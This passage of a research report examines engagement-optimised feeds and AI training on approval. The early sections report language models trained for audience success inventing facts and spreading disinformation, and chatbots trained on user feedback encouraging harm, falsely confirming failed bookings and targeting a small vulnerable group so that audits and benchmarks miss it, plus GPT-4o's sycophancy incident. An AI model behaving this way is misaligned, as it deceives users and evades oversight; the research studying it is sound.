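| Social media | Disinformation | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Encouraging harmful behaviour | +7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | +2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

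Most faults became more common, though usually from a low starting point. The largest rise was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which increased by 189%, from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to about 49. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a trained model's post gave the number as 80. The simulated readers saw the posts but not the article, so they could not tell that a figure was invented and vote against the post.

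Success and deception did not always rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular and less often false. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but barely increased sales. The abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent by combining results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the training method that produced that gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. It also pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism.

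The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of by biographies. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism still increased. But election disinformation did not change on average, and social media disinformation rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method.

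Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but false claims may not have been the reason.

A follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), describes experiments that rewarded language models for changing a reader's beliefs. Rewarding belief change alone substantially increased misaligned behaviour (conduct that developers would not want), including fabrication, though some of the fabrication could have been ordinary model error. Giving the model explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting point and a reward that took its conduct into account could make it better behaved and more persuasive. Deception may therefore be an easy way to persuade people, but not the most effective way.

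### When users' approval is the reward

Chatbot companies can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this with simulated users and a Llama model that had already had safety training. In one setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot got better feedback if it said the booking had gone through. The chatbot learned both harmful behaviours within a few rounds of training. Similar behaviour emerged in other models, including a larger one with 27 billion parameters.

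None of this required long-term planning. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and extending them to as many as ten did not make the behaviour much worse, although training was unstable at that length. A system optimised one step ahead has less incentive to change its users for later gain, but it can still exploit weaknesses they already have, like the impulsive self in Shirali's model.

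Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while the other 98% got appropriate advice. A check on a random sample of users could easily miss this, and the chatbot scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

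The remedies they tried only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

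When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about anything like intent.

OpenAI encountered a milder form of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

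The update got through testing partly because users liked it. A/B tests with a small number of users and most of the offline tests had good results, but none of the tests required for launch measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway based on the user data, and later called this the wrong decision. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

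This is a real case of unintended drift, although OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery beforehand. Several changes went out at once, so the case doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed. Neither statement measures any effect on what users believed.

Experiments with people help explain why approval can be a poor guide. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), flattering replies about a personal conflict raised participants' ratings of how right they were by 2.1 points and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 1.3 points. Yet participants rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Rathje and colleagues (2025), cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), found that flattering AI made attitudes more extreme and increased overconfidence,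 which is closer to a weakened ability to weigh evidence than anything in the simulations. The size of such effects depends on the comparison, since a chatbot that argues back may make people less certain, so *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares flattery with a neutral chatbot. Ordinary chatbots may also flatter less than experimental ones. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the deliberately flattering versions flattered more than every other model tested, and flattery did not increase substantially over time.

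### Concentrated attention without engagement ranking

Some patterns that people blame on engagement ranking may arise without it. Larooij and Törnberg argue from their simulated platform that posting, reposting and following are enough to concentrate attention and give partisan users more influence. A repost introduces a user's followers to someone they may not know, and some then follow that person. People's choices about what to repost therefore affect who becomes visible, even if no software ranks the posts.

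Their basic simulation does not quite test this, because its feed favoured widely reposted posts. A better test is the version that showed strangers' newest posts instead. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when all accounts have equal shares to nearly 1 when one account has everything. In this version it fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. The most popular account had 56 followers on average, compared with 203 in the basic version.

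Ranking therefore caused much of the concentration in this simulation, though plenty remained without it. Political segregation did not fall without ranking, though much of it may have come from the caricatured user descriptions. The link between partisanship and influence grew stronger without ranking, but it was weak to begin with. Across five runs of the basic simulation, the correlation between partisanship and follower count ranged from 0.01 to 0.14.

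Changing the ranking criteria made some difference. When Larooij and Törnberg promoted posts that showed signs of empathy and reasoning, the share of links that crossed party lines rose from about 8% to 13%, and the association between partisanship and influence weakened. But attention became slightly more concentrated, because a few high-scoring posts received most of it.

### From simulated audiences to deployed feeds

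Nearly all of these results depend on using software in place of people, which can work for some purposes. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated 13,835 users and found that adding verified news to their feeds increased their engagement with news, in line with a comparable study of people. Moving news higher in the feed had the largest effect in the simulation, but the comparison with people covered only the addition of news posts.

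It is harder to know whether simulated readers respond to false or frightening claims as people would. El and Zou point out that real users can use outside knowledge and penalise a fabrication, so their experiment may exaggerate how effective fabrication is.

The rewards were also simpler than those of a deployed feed, which combines many signals, including some that can count against a post. El and Zou's audience had to choose one of two messages on the same subject and could not scroll past both. Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users so that harmful replies would earn good feedback.

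A bigger difference is that feeds rank posts rather than write them. A language model trained for engagement can change 78 deaths to 80, but a ranking system can only choose the order in which existing posts appear. El and Zou's results are therefore better evidence of what people might post, especially when they write with a language model, than of what a feed would select. The simulated recommenders are closer to a feed in this respect. But the most manipulative ones planned over a whole session, whereas the rankers that LinkedIn and X describe score each post by the user's likely response to it.

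## Company documents and ranking code

At a real company, unlike in a simulation, somebody may have wanted the distortion or known about it. Leaked documents and published code are the most direct evidence on this, but both are partial because leakers choose which documents to copy and companies choose which code to release. Gizmodo, which published many of Facebook's internal files, called the view they give "unfiltered, if fragmented".

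### Facebook and the angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook gave its users five emoji reactions besides the like: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. From 2017 its ranking counted each of them as five likes, according to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The theory was that posts with many reactions kept people on Facebook. Nieman Lab (2021) adds that the company took a reaction as a sign of a stronger emotional impression than a like. An angry reaction therefore raised a post's ranking as much as a "love" did.

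In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg said the aim was to help friends and family connect, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The company also had a business reason, since engagement had been falling. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the point values that the Wall Street Journal found in company documents. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, a message or a fuller reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the total for the relationship between the two people.

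With these point values, a post with 100 likes scores 100 points. A post with 20 likes, ten angry reactions and five significant comments scores 20 + 50 + 150 = 220, whether the comments are congratulations or insults.

Before the change, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and used the answers to help set the weights, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. In response to the leaks, Facebook spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had tested several versions before launch and that the goal was to improve people's experience, Canal Meio reported. The surveys support the claim that the company meant well, but they covered exchanges between people and were unlikely to reveal that a political page could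 earn the same points by starting an argument.

Some staff saw the problem early. One wrote that favouring "controversial" posts, including those that make users angry, could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait "inadvertently". A colleague answered, "It's possible." The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Facebook's files also quoted a 2018 email of warning from Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed. He pointed to a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's articles on self-care and animals struggled. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, but he was complaining about a change that had rewarded one of BuzzFeed's own posts.

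In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook had cut the ranking weight of every emoji reaction to that of four likes in 2018. Staff proposed treating anger differently in 2019, but the company did not set the angry reaction's weight to zero until September 2020. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same.

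That last result is less surprising given how rare angry reactions were. Users clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week in 2020, against 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions would have added only about 3% to the points from likes. But on a single post with 1,000 likes and 1,000 angry reactions, they would have made up 5,000 of the 6,000 points. Facebook could therefore change which posts ranked highest without any visible loss in its overall figures.

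Ignorance could plausibly explain the 2017 weight, but it is a poor explanation for the weight that remained after the 2019 findings. A decision about reshares is clearer evidence that Facebook knew of a side effect. Staff proposed that the ranking stop favouring posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares, where misinformation was common. Facebook made this change for civic and health posts in 2020. According to an internal message obtained by The Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. The company weighed the side effect against MSI and left part of it in place. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president, told the newspaper that people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that the company had a team to deal with this.

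None of these documents describes anger or misinformation as a goal. Facebook's staff counted false and toxic material, but the leaked findings contain no measure of whether readers became worse at estimating a risk or weighing evidence. The company could have known a good deal about what was in the posts and very little about how they affected readers' judgement.

Facebook's feed has also moved away from the aim stated in 2018. In November 2025, a US federal judge ruling on a competition case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at content from friends. The feed had changed many times since 2018, so this figure can't be attributed to the MSI weights. It does show how little a company's description of its ranking reveals about the feed a few years later.

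### The weights at Twitter and X

Twitter published much of its ranking code in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company, and readers immediately disagreed about what it rewarded. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) reproduces a list that gave a like 30 points, a retweet 20 and a reply only 1. These numbers appear to belong to an earlier stage that finds candidate posts. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives the weights for the final ranking stage, which had almost the opposite order. A like was worth 0.5 and a reply 13.5, or 75 if the post's author answered the reply. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes another reading in which a reply was worth 27 retweets, but it was actually worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets.

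X, as Musk renamed the company, released code for a new system in January 2026. The system uses a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) adapted from the company's Grok-1, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A much larger release in August included the weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main positive weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the negative weights for 2023, and two readings of the newer code, JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, give those for 2026.

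| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | none | 20 |
| Negative feedback (in 2026, "not interested") | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The weights in the table multiply predicted probabilities and, according to a comment in the code, also compensate for how rare some actions are. A copied link has 40 times the weight of a like, but this does not mean that X values one copied link as much as 40 likes. If a user has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.05% chance of copying its link, the predicted like adds 0.02 to the post's score and the predicted copy adds 0.01. For the same reason, a report does not cancel 468 likes, as JOPR points out in response to a popular claim. The formula subtracts nothing for reports that other people have already made.

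These weights give new scores for the two invented posts from the start of the report. The calm post had a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and the provocative one had a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. In 2023 the calm post would have scored 0.19 and the provocative one 0.70. In August 2026 the scores would be 0.10 and 0.27. The provocative post still scores more than twice as high, although X has cut the reply weight by more than half.

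As in the earlier example, negative weights can reverse this order. Under the August weights, the provocative post loses its lead if the viewer is just 0.4 percentage points more likely to press "not interested" on it than on the calm post. Whether X favours provocation therefore depends on how well the trained model predicts which arguments a viewer will enjoy and which will annoy them, and on how often annoyed viewers press the button.

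In a documented change, X raised the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between users who follow each other. The provocative post then scores 1.02 and the calm one 0.25, and a difference of 1.8 percentage points in "not interested" would cancel the lead. The change is evidently meant to encourage conversation between people who know each other. Facebook gave much the same reason in 2018.

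The software then adjusts the weighted sum. Posts from strangers keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5%, and later ones keep less. If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, the software ranks the post below all others. None of these steps depends on whether a post is accurate or how certain its claims are.

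X has kept changing the weights. By Mick's reading of each release, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, while the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore grew in absolute terms but became slightly milder relative to likes. One unit of "not interested" offset 86 likes in August and offsets 79 now.

The autumn releases also contain signs that X's engineers know what the reply weight encourages. Since November the code has included labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says that predicted replies no longer count towards the rank of a post with the reply label, although a switch that would confirm this is missing from the public code. Another feature, meant to detect what X calls "negativity", would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it drew more than seven reposts per 100 likes, or far more link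 clicks than usual. The feature is switched off, perhaps until it has been tested, but its existence makes it hard for X to claim that it never considered the problem.

Musk wants to move the ranking further from visible reactions. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that he said in October 2026 that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. The August code gave each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004. If the prediction is entered in plain seconds, a minute of viewing adds 0.24, about as much as a 5% chance of a reply. Viewing time is harder to inflate by provoking a quarrel, but a frightening story can also keep people reading to the end.

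### What the code leaves out

A ranking system consists of instructions that people wrote and a model whose millions of internal numbers come from training on users' behaviour. X has published most of its instructions. Its head of product, Keith Coleman, told the news site TechCrunch that outsiders can run some of the systems, including the ranker, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But the August release lacks the live model's trained numbers, the indexes it searches and the method for building each user's history, according to the anonymous guide *What's missing* (2026). Some of the cut-offs for filtering posts appear only as a placeholder, 9.99.

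The missing part matters more for unintended drift. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that two algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data, because the patterns come from the users. If angry posts tend to draw replies, the model will learn this even if no line of code mentions anger. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, makes the same point about political bias, which a model can pick up from engagement without instructions.

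Published code therefore reveals a feed's explicit rules but little about its learned tendencies. For example, X's code includes a special filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, with the relevant law quoted above it. If the public code matches the code on X's servers, the absence of a rule favouring outrage is evidence against a plan to promote outrage through explicit rules. The feed may still amplify outrage through what its ranking model has learned. Researchers interviewed in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) objected to the January release on similar grounds.

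Outsiders need records of which posts the system showed to whom in order to find a learned tendency. X has been less willing to share these records. In December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large online platforms, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The other grounds were its paid blue ticks and its advertising archive. The Commission made no finding in that decision on how the feed ranks posts.

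### Watch time and satisfaction at YouTube

YouTube has changed the objective of its recommendations twice, each time because the previous one had unintended results. At first they favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 YouTube began to favour watch time, reasoning that viewers who had been tricked would soon leave. Cristos Goodrow, then the engineer in charge of recommendations, described the next change in a 2021 company article. Viewers might spend an evening on videos they later thought a waste, so YouTube asked some of them to rate what they had watched from one to five stars. Only videos with four or five stars counted towards "valued watch time". Since few people answer surveys, YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

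The ratings are close to what Kleinberg and colleagues' well-meaning platform would need to distinguish an hour that a user enjoyed on reflection from one that the user prolonged on impulse. But they measure satisfaction, not how accurately a video informed anyone.

Goodrow also reported that when YouTube began to demote salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. This is the company's own account, and it had an interest in giving it. If the result is right, sensational material had been reducing the watch time YouTube was optimising for, and a system based only on each viewer's next choice would not have detected the loss.

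People who have built ranking systems at other companies report a similar pattern. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) is based on a day-long workshop where 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms, tried to agree on 20 propositions. They found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes users more likely to return. Adding measures of quality, or survey answers about individual posts, can raise retention further. These signals are harder to use at scale because there are far fewer survey answers than clicks and the trade-offs are complex.

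Timing may explain why companies often leave them out. Suppose a change immediately reduces engagement by 1%, then recovers 0.2 percentage points a month as satisfied users return more often. Engagement would be back to its original level after five months and higher from then on, but a company relying on a four-week A/B test would reject the change. It could leave a harmful ranking in place for years, with each decision looking sensible on the data available.

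The workshop's results also suggest that such remedies might have limited effects. Changes to ranking can alter how often people report bad experiences such as harassment, but they seldom shift satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for an ordinary company experiment to detect. Ranking may have little influence on attitudes, or A/B tests may fail to detect it. The participants reported no tests of whether users judged probabilities better.

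Regulators have begun to ask what companies knew about designs that maximise the time users spend. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that the video service TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on it at night and how often people opened it. The features at issue included endless scrolling, automatic play and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok rejected the findings. They are relevant to intent because they describe warning signs in the company's own usage data, but they concern health and compulsion and provide no evidence about users' beliefs.

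### Boosting on purpose

Some distortions of the feed are deliberate. In February 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Musk had been angry that his post about the Super Bowl drew fewer views than one by President Biden. According to the report, which was based on staff interviews and internal messages, about 80 engineers worked on the problem, and Twitter then multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. The next day, his posts filled many users' feeds. The code that Twitter published the following month contained a label, "author_is_elon", along with labels for Republican and Democratic authors. Twitter said that it used these only to collect statistics, and the labels alone do not show that it boosted anyone's posts.

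TikTok has routinely done something similar. Forbes reported in January 2023 that TikTok staff could push chosen videos to a set number of views, a practice known inside the company as "heating". According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for 1–2% of daily views.

These cases look quite different from Facebook's angry reactions. In these cases, someone picks an author or a video, and a rule raises it whatever users do. Facebook applied the same angry-reaction rule to every post, and the harm came from which posts happened to attract anger. Facebook also chose not to change the rule, but the documents describe staff arguing over an unwelcome side effect, which would make little sense if that effect had been the purpose.

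Even so, the intent Platformer described concerned only reach. Nothing in its report suggests that Musk or the engineers wanted readers to misjudge any fact.

Genuine ignorance is the hardest grade to document because a company keeps no record of what it failed to notice. The nearest example is a fault that X fixed in July 2026, which may have filled the main feed with too much material from accounts that users did not follow. MediaPost's *X* (2026) describes the fault as a possible factor in the service's volatility. Nobody seems to have planned it, but an error in ordinary code is easier to find and reverse than a tendency that a model has learned from its users.

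## Audits of live feeds and records of what posters learn

A ranking model's learned tendencies affect which posts it selects, but they don't appear in published code. To audit a feed, researchers compare the posts a service shows real people with those the same people would have seen under another ranking. The comparison is usually with each person's own chronological feed, which controls for the accounts they follow. Researchers can do this without the company's help, because a browser extension can copy the feed from a user's screen.

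### The same users under two rankings

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter in February 2023, a few months before it became X. They recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person, hiding the screen while doing so. At the same time, the researchers collected the first ten posts from the person's chronological feed. In an earlier version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) reported that on average only 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds.

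Participants then saw all the posts mixed together in random order. For each one they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it. If they considered a post political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the author's opponents, and whether it changed how they felt about each side.

The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, which here measure how much chronological feeds vary from person to person. If that variation follows a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 in anger would put an average feed above about 68% of chronological feeds.

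| Participants' judgement | Engagement-based feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
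| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see posts like it | +0.06 |

The difference in anger was even larger among political posts, at 0.75. Of the political posts in the engagement-based feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. For hostility to opponents, the figures were 46% and 38%.

These percentages give an estimate of *a*, the number in the biased-sample model for how much more readily a ranking shows one kind of post than others. A rise from 52% to 62% implies an *a* of about 1.5. If the ranking favoured crime reports as strongly, which nobody has measured, crime reports that made up 6% of the available posts would fill 8.7% of the feed, compared with 16% in the invented example with *a* = 3.

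The two feeds differ in more than ranking, since the engagement-based one can also include posts from strangers. Posts that participants did not consider political counted as zero for partisanship and hostility, so a larger number of political posts could explain part of the rise in those two scores. However, the percentages show that the political posts were also more hostile.

Milli and colleagues expected the engagement-based feed to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test whether their rankings bring users back. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed. Readers reported more of all four emotions measured, including both happiness and anger.

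Participants slightly preferred the posts in the engagement-based feed overall, but for political posts they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based feed, so for political posts, what people did differed from what they said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues tested a feed based on stated preference by re-ranking each person's roughly twenty posts by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and keeping the top ten. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's engagement-based feed. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing posts by the other side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Posts from the other side had made up 16% of political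 posts in the engagement-based feed, compared with 11% in the chronological one.

A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore show them fewer challenges to their own side's mistakes. This side effect may be avoidable. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, hostility fell considerably and the feed did not shift towards the reader's own side. But they had only about twenty posts per person to choose from, half of them already chosen for engagement, so a platform choosing from thousands might get a different result.

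About 77% of the participants leaned left, and they were younger than Twitter users in general. The audit began three days before Platformer reported that Twitter was boosting Musk's own posts, so a few posts may have ranked highly for reasons unrelated to engagement. The comparison probably also understates the long-term effect of ranking, because people find some of the accounts they follow through the ranked feed and, as in the copying model, any changes posters make to suit the ranking also reach the chronological feed.

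The audit is good evidence for the first link in the chain, that ranking favours emotional posts, at least on Twitter in early 2023. It provides little evidence about the third link, because participants reported their feelings about political groups immediately after reading each post and did not estimate any facts.

### Users' values and the role of replies

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked whether X's ranking favours the things its users care about. In September and October 2024, they recruited a nationally representative sample of 715 American users and collected two feeds from each: the ranked "For You" feed and the "Following" feed of posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements scored the posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and achievement,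 from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Participants rated how important the same values were to them.

The researchers then measured which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the ranked feed. They considered only followed accounts, so posts from strangers cannot explain the result, although they might explain the result of the Twitter audit.

For each person, they compared the order of the 19 values by personal importance with their order by amplification. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means they are opposite. The values in posts available from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with users' own values, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation for the values the ranking amplified was −0.15. This relationship is weak, but it means that a system meant to find what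 people value tended to amplify the values they considered less important.

| Compared with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a repeat study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

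People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. Replies were different, especially among Democrats, who replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with their values. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they object to, the model learns to predict those replies, and the feed then shows them more such posts. They add that this explanation still needs an experimental test.

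Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. For 68 replies and 932 likes, the replies would contribute 68 × 27 = 1,836 units and the likes 932. Replies would then account for about two thirds of the total, so a rare action can dominate a ranking. The evidence about replies is limited, however, because the researchers had only 961 engagement events from 149 people, and the correlations for replies appear to depend on about 65 replies.

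X responded that it had since changed the ranking. The code it released in August 2026 weights a reply ten times as much as a like, down from 27 times. In the same example, replies would contribute about 42% of the total. Nobody has repeated the audit on the new system.

Some accounts of the study went further than its results. Stanford University (2026) reported that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts show the opposite. 404 Media's headline, *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026), refers to posts designed to provoke anger, but Epstein and colleagues scored values and did not measure anger. The ranking most favoured following rules, the security of society, and tradition, and it demoted caring and dependability. Security is the closest of these to risk, but a post can express concern for public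 safety without implying anything about how common a danger is.

A feed ranked by its user's chosen values would look very different from X's. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), participants chose which values to promote, and software re-ranked their X feeds accordingly. Across 188 of these feeds, the new order had an average correlation of 0.06 with X's order, on a measure that compares pairs of posts. The two rankings agreed on which post in a pair should come first about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

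### What people click on and what they share

Ranking models learn from engagement, so which posts draw engagement matters. The best experimental evidence comes from Upworthy, an American website that grew quickly from 2012 by making stories spread on social media. Upworthy chose headlines by showing randomly chosen visitors different ones for the same story and counting the clicks on each.

In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these tests, in which visitors saw 53,699 headlines about 205 million times. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. One extra negative word would therefore raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or 32 more clicks per 100,000 views.

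Because the story stayed the same within each test, its topic cannot explain the difference. However, Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words, and two headlines usually differ in several ways. In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) give an example of two headlines for the same story. The one with a negative emotion word had a click rate of 12.3%, and the one with a positive emotion word had 5.5%. If each word changes clicks by only a percent or two, most of that gap must have had other causes.

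Words associated with fear lowered clicks, which counts against the idea that frightening material always does well. Sad words raised clicks slightly, words associated with anger made no clear difference, and moral words reduced clicks. In a more exploratory analysis, some combinations of emotions, such as outrage and disapproval, went with more clicks.

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. They counted the emotional words and mentions of each political side in each post, and compared the counts with how often people shared it.

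| Each additional word of this kind | Clicks on Upworthy headlines | Shares of political and news posts |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | +2.3% | +14% |
| Positive | −1.0% | −5% |
| Moral (for shares, moral and emotional) | fewer clicks | +10% |
| Naming the other political side | not measured | +67% |

Naming the other side had by far the strongest association with sharing. The association was stronger for politicians (99% per word) than for news organisations (41%). Posts that named the other side also had many more angry reactions on Facebook. Mentions of the poster's own side had no clear overall effect.

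Counting words doesn't separate attacks from reports, though. One of the most shared posts from liberal media only announced that President Trump had been impeached, but it counted as a post about the other side. The study is also correlational, so Rathje and colleagues could not tell how much of the extra sharing happened because the platforms' ranking had already shown these posts to more people.

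Estimates for moral and emotional language also vary. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites an earlier study by the psychologist William Brady and colleagues that found about 20% more retweets for each word that was both moral and emotional. Milli and colleagues note that attempts to replicate such findings have had mixed results. The pattern also depends on a post's subject. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* reports that in tweets mentioning research papers on COVID-19, each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words had no clear effect.

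Robertson and colleagues suggest that clicking and sharing differ because clicking is private. People who share a post are also telling others who they are and which side they are on. If this is right, the emotions a ranking favours depend on the behaviour it rewards. A feed that rewards reshares and replies would favour attacks on opponents, while one that rewards clicks would favour sad headlines, though less strongly.

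### What happens when toxic posts disappear

These studies relate words to engagement with single posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested whether toxic material also keeps people on a service. For six weeks, their browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. These users spent less time on the services and saw fewer adverts than the comparison group, and their own posts were less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxicity arouses curiosity, and that people may engage more with toxic content without being better off.

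A company that judges A/B tests by time spent would favour the version of the feed with more toxic material, and so could begin to drift towards promoting abuse without intending to. Facebook seems to have faced this choice. Rathje and colleagues cite a newspaper report that the company tested a feature to demote posts that users had rated "bad for the world". Engagement fell, and Facebook did not approve the feature.

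In another experiment on Twitter, which Milli and colleagues cite, Piccardi and colleagues moved posts that were very hostile to political opponents further down the feed, and people liked and shared posts as much as before. This doesn't directly contradict the experiment that hid toxic material of all kinds and found effects on time and adverts. Piccardi and colleagues moved only one kind of political post and counted likes and shares, and someone could spend less time on a service and still press "like" as often. Together, the experiments suggest that a platform could reduce political hostility without losing much revenue, but that removing all toxic material might reduce its revenue.

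### How rewards change what people post

The copying model shows how small differences in reward can change what people post if they learn from those differences. Upworthy made this learning routine. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story, and the site ran 32,487 tests between January 2013 and April 2015, about 40 a day.

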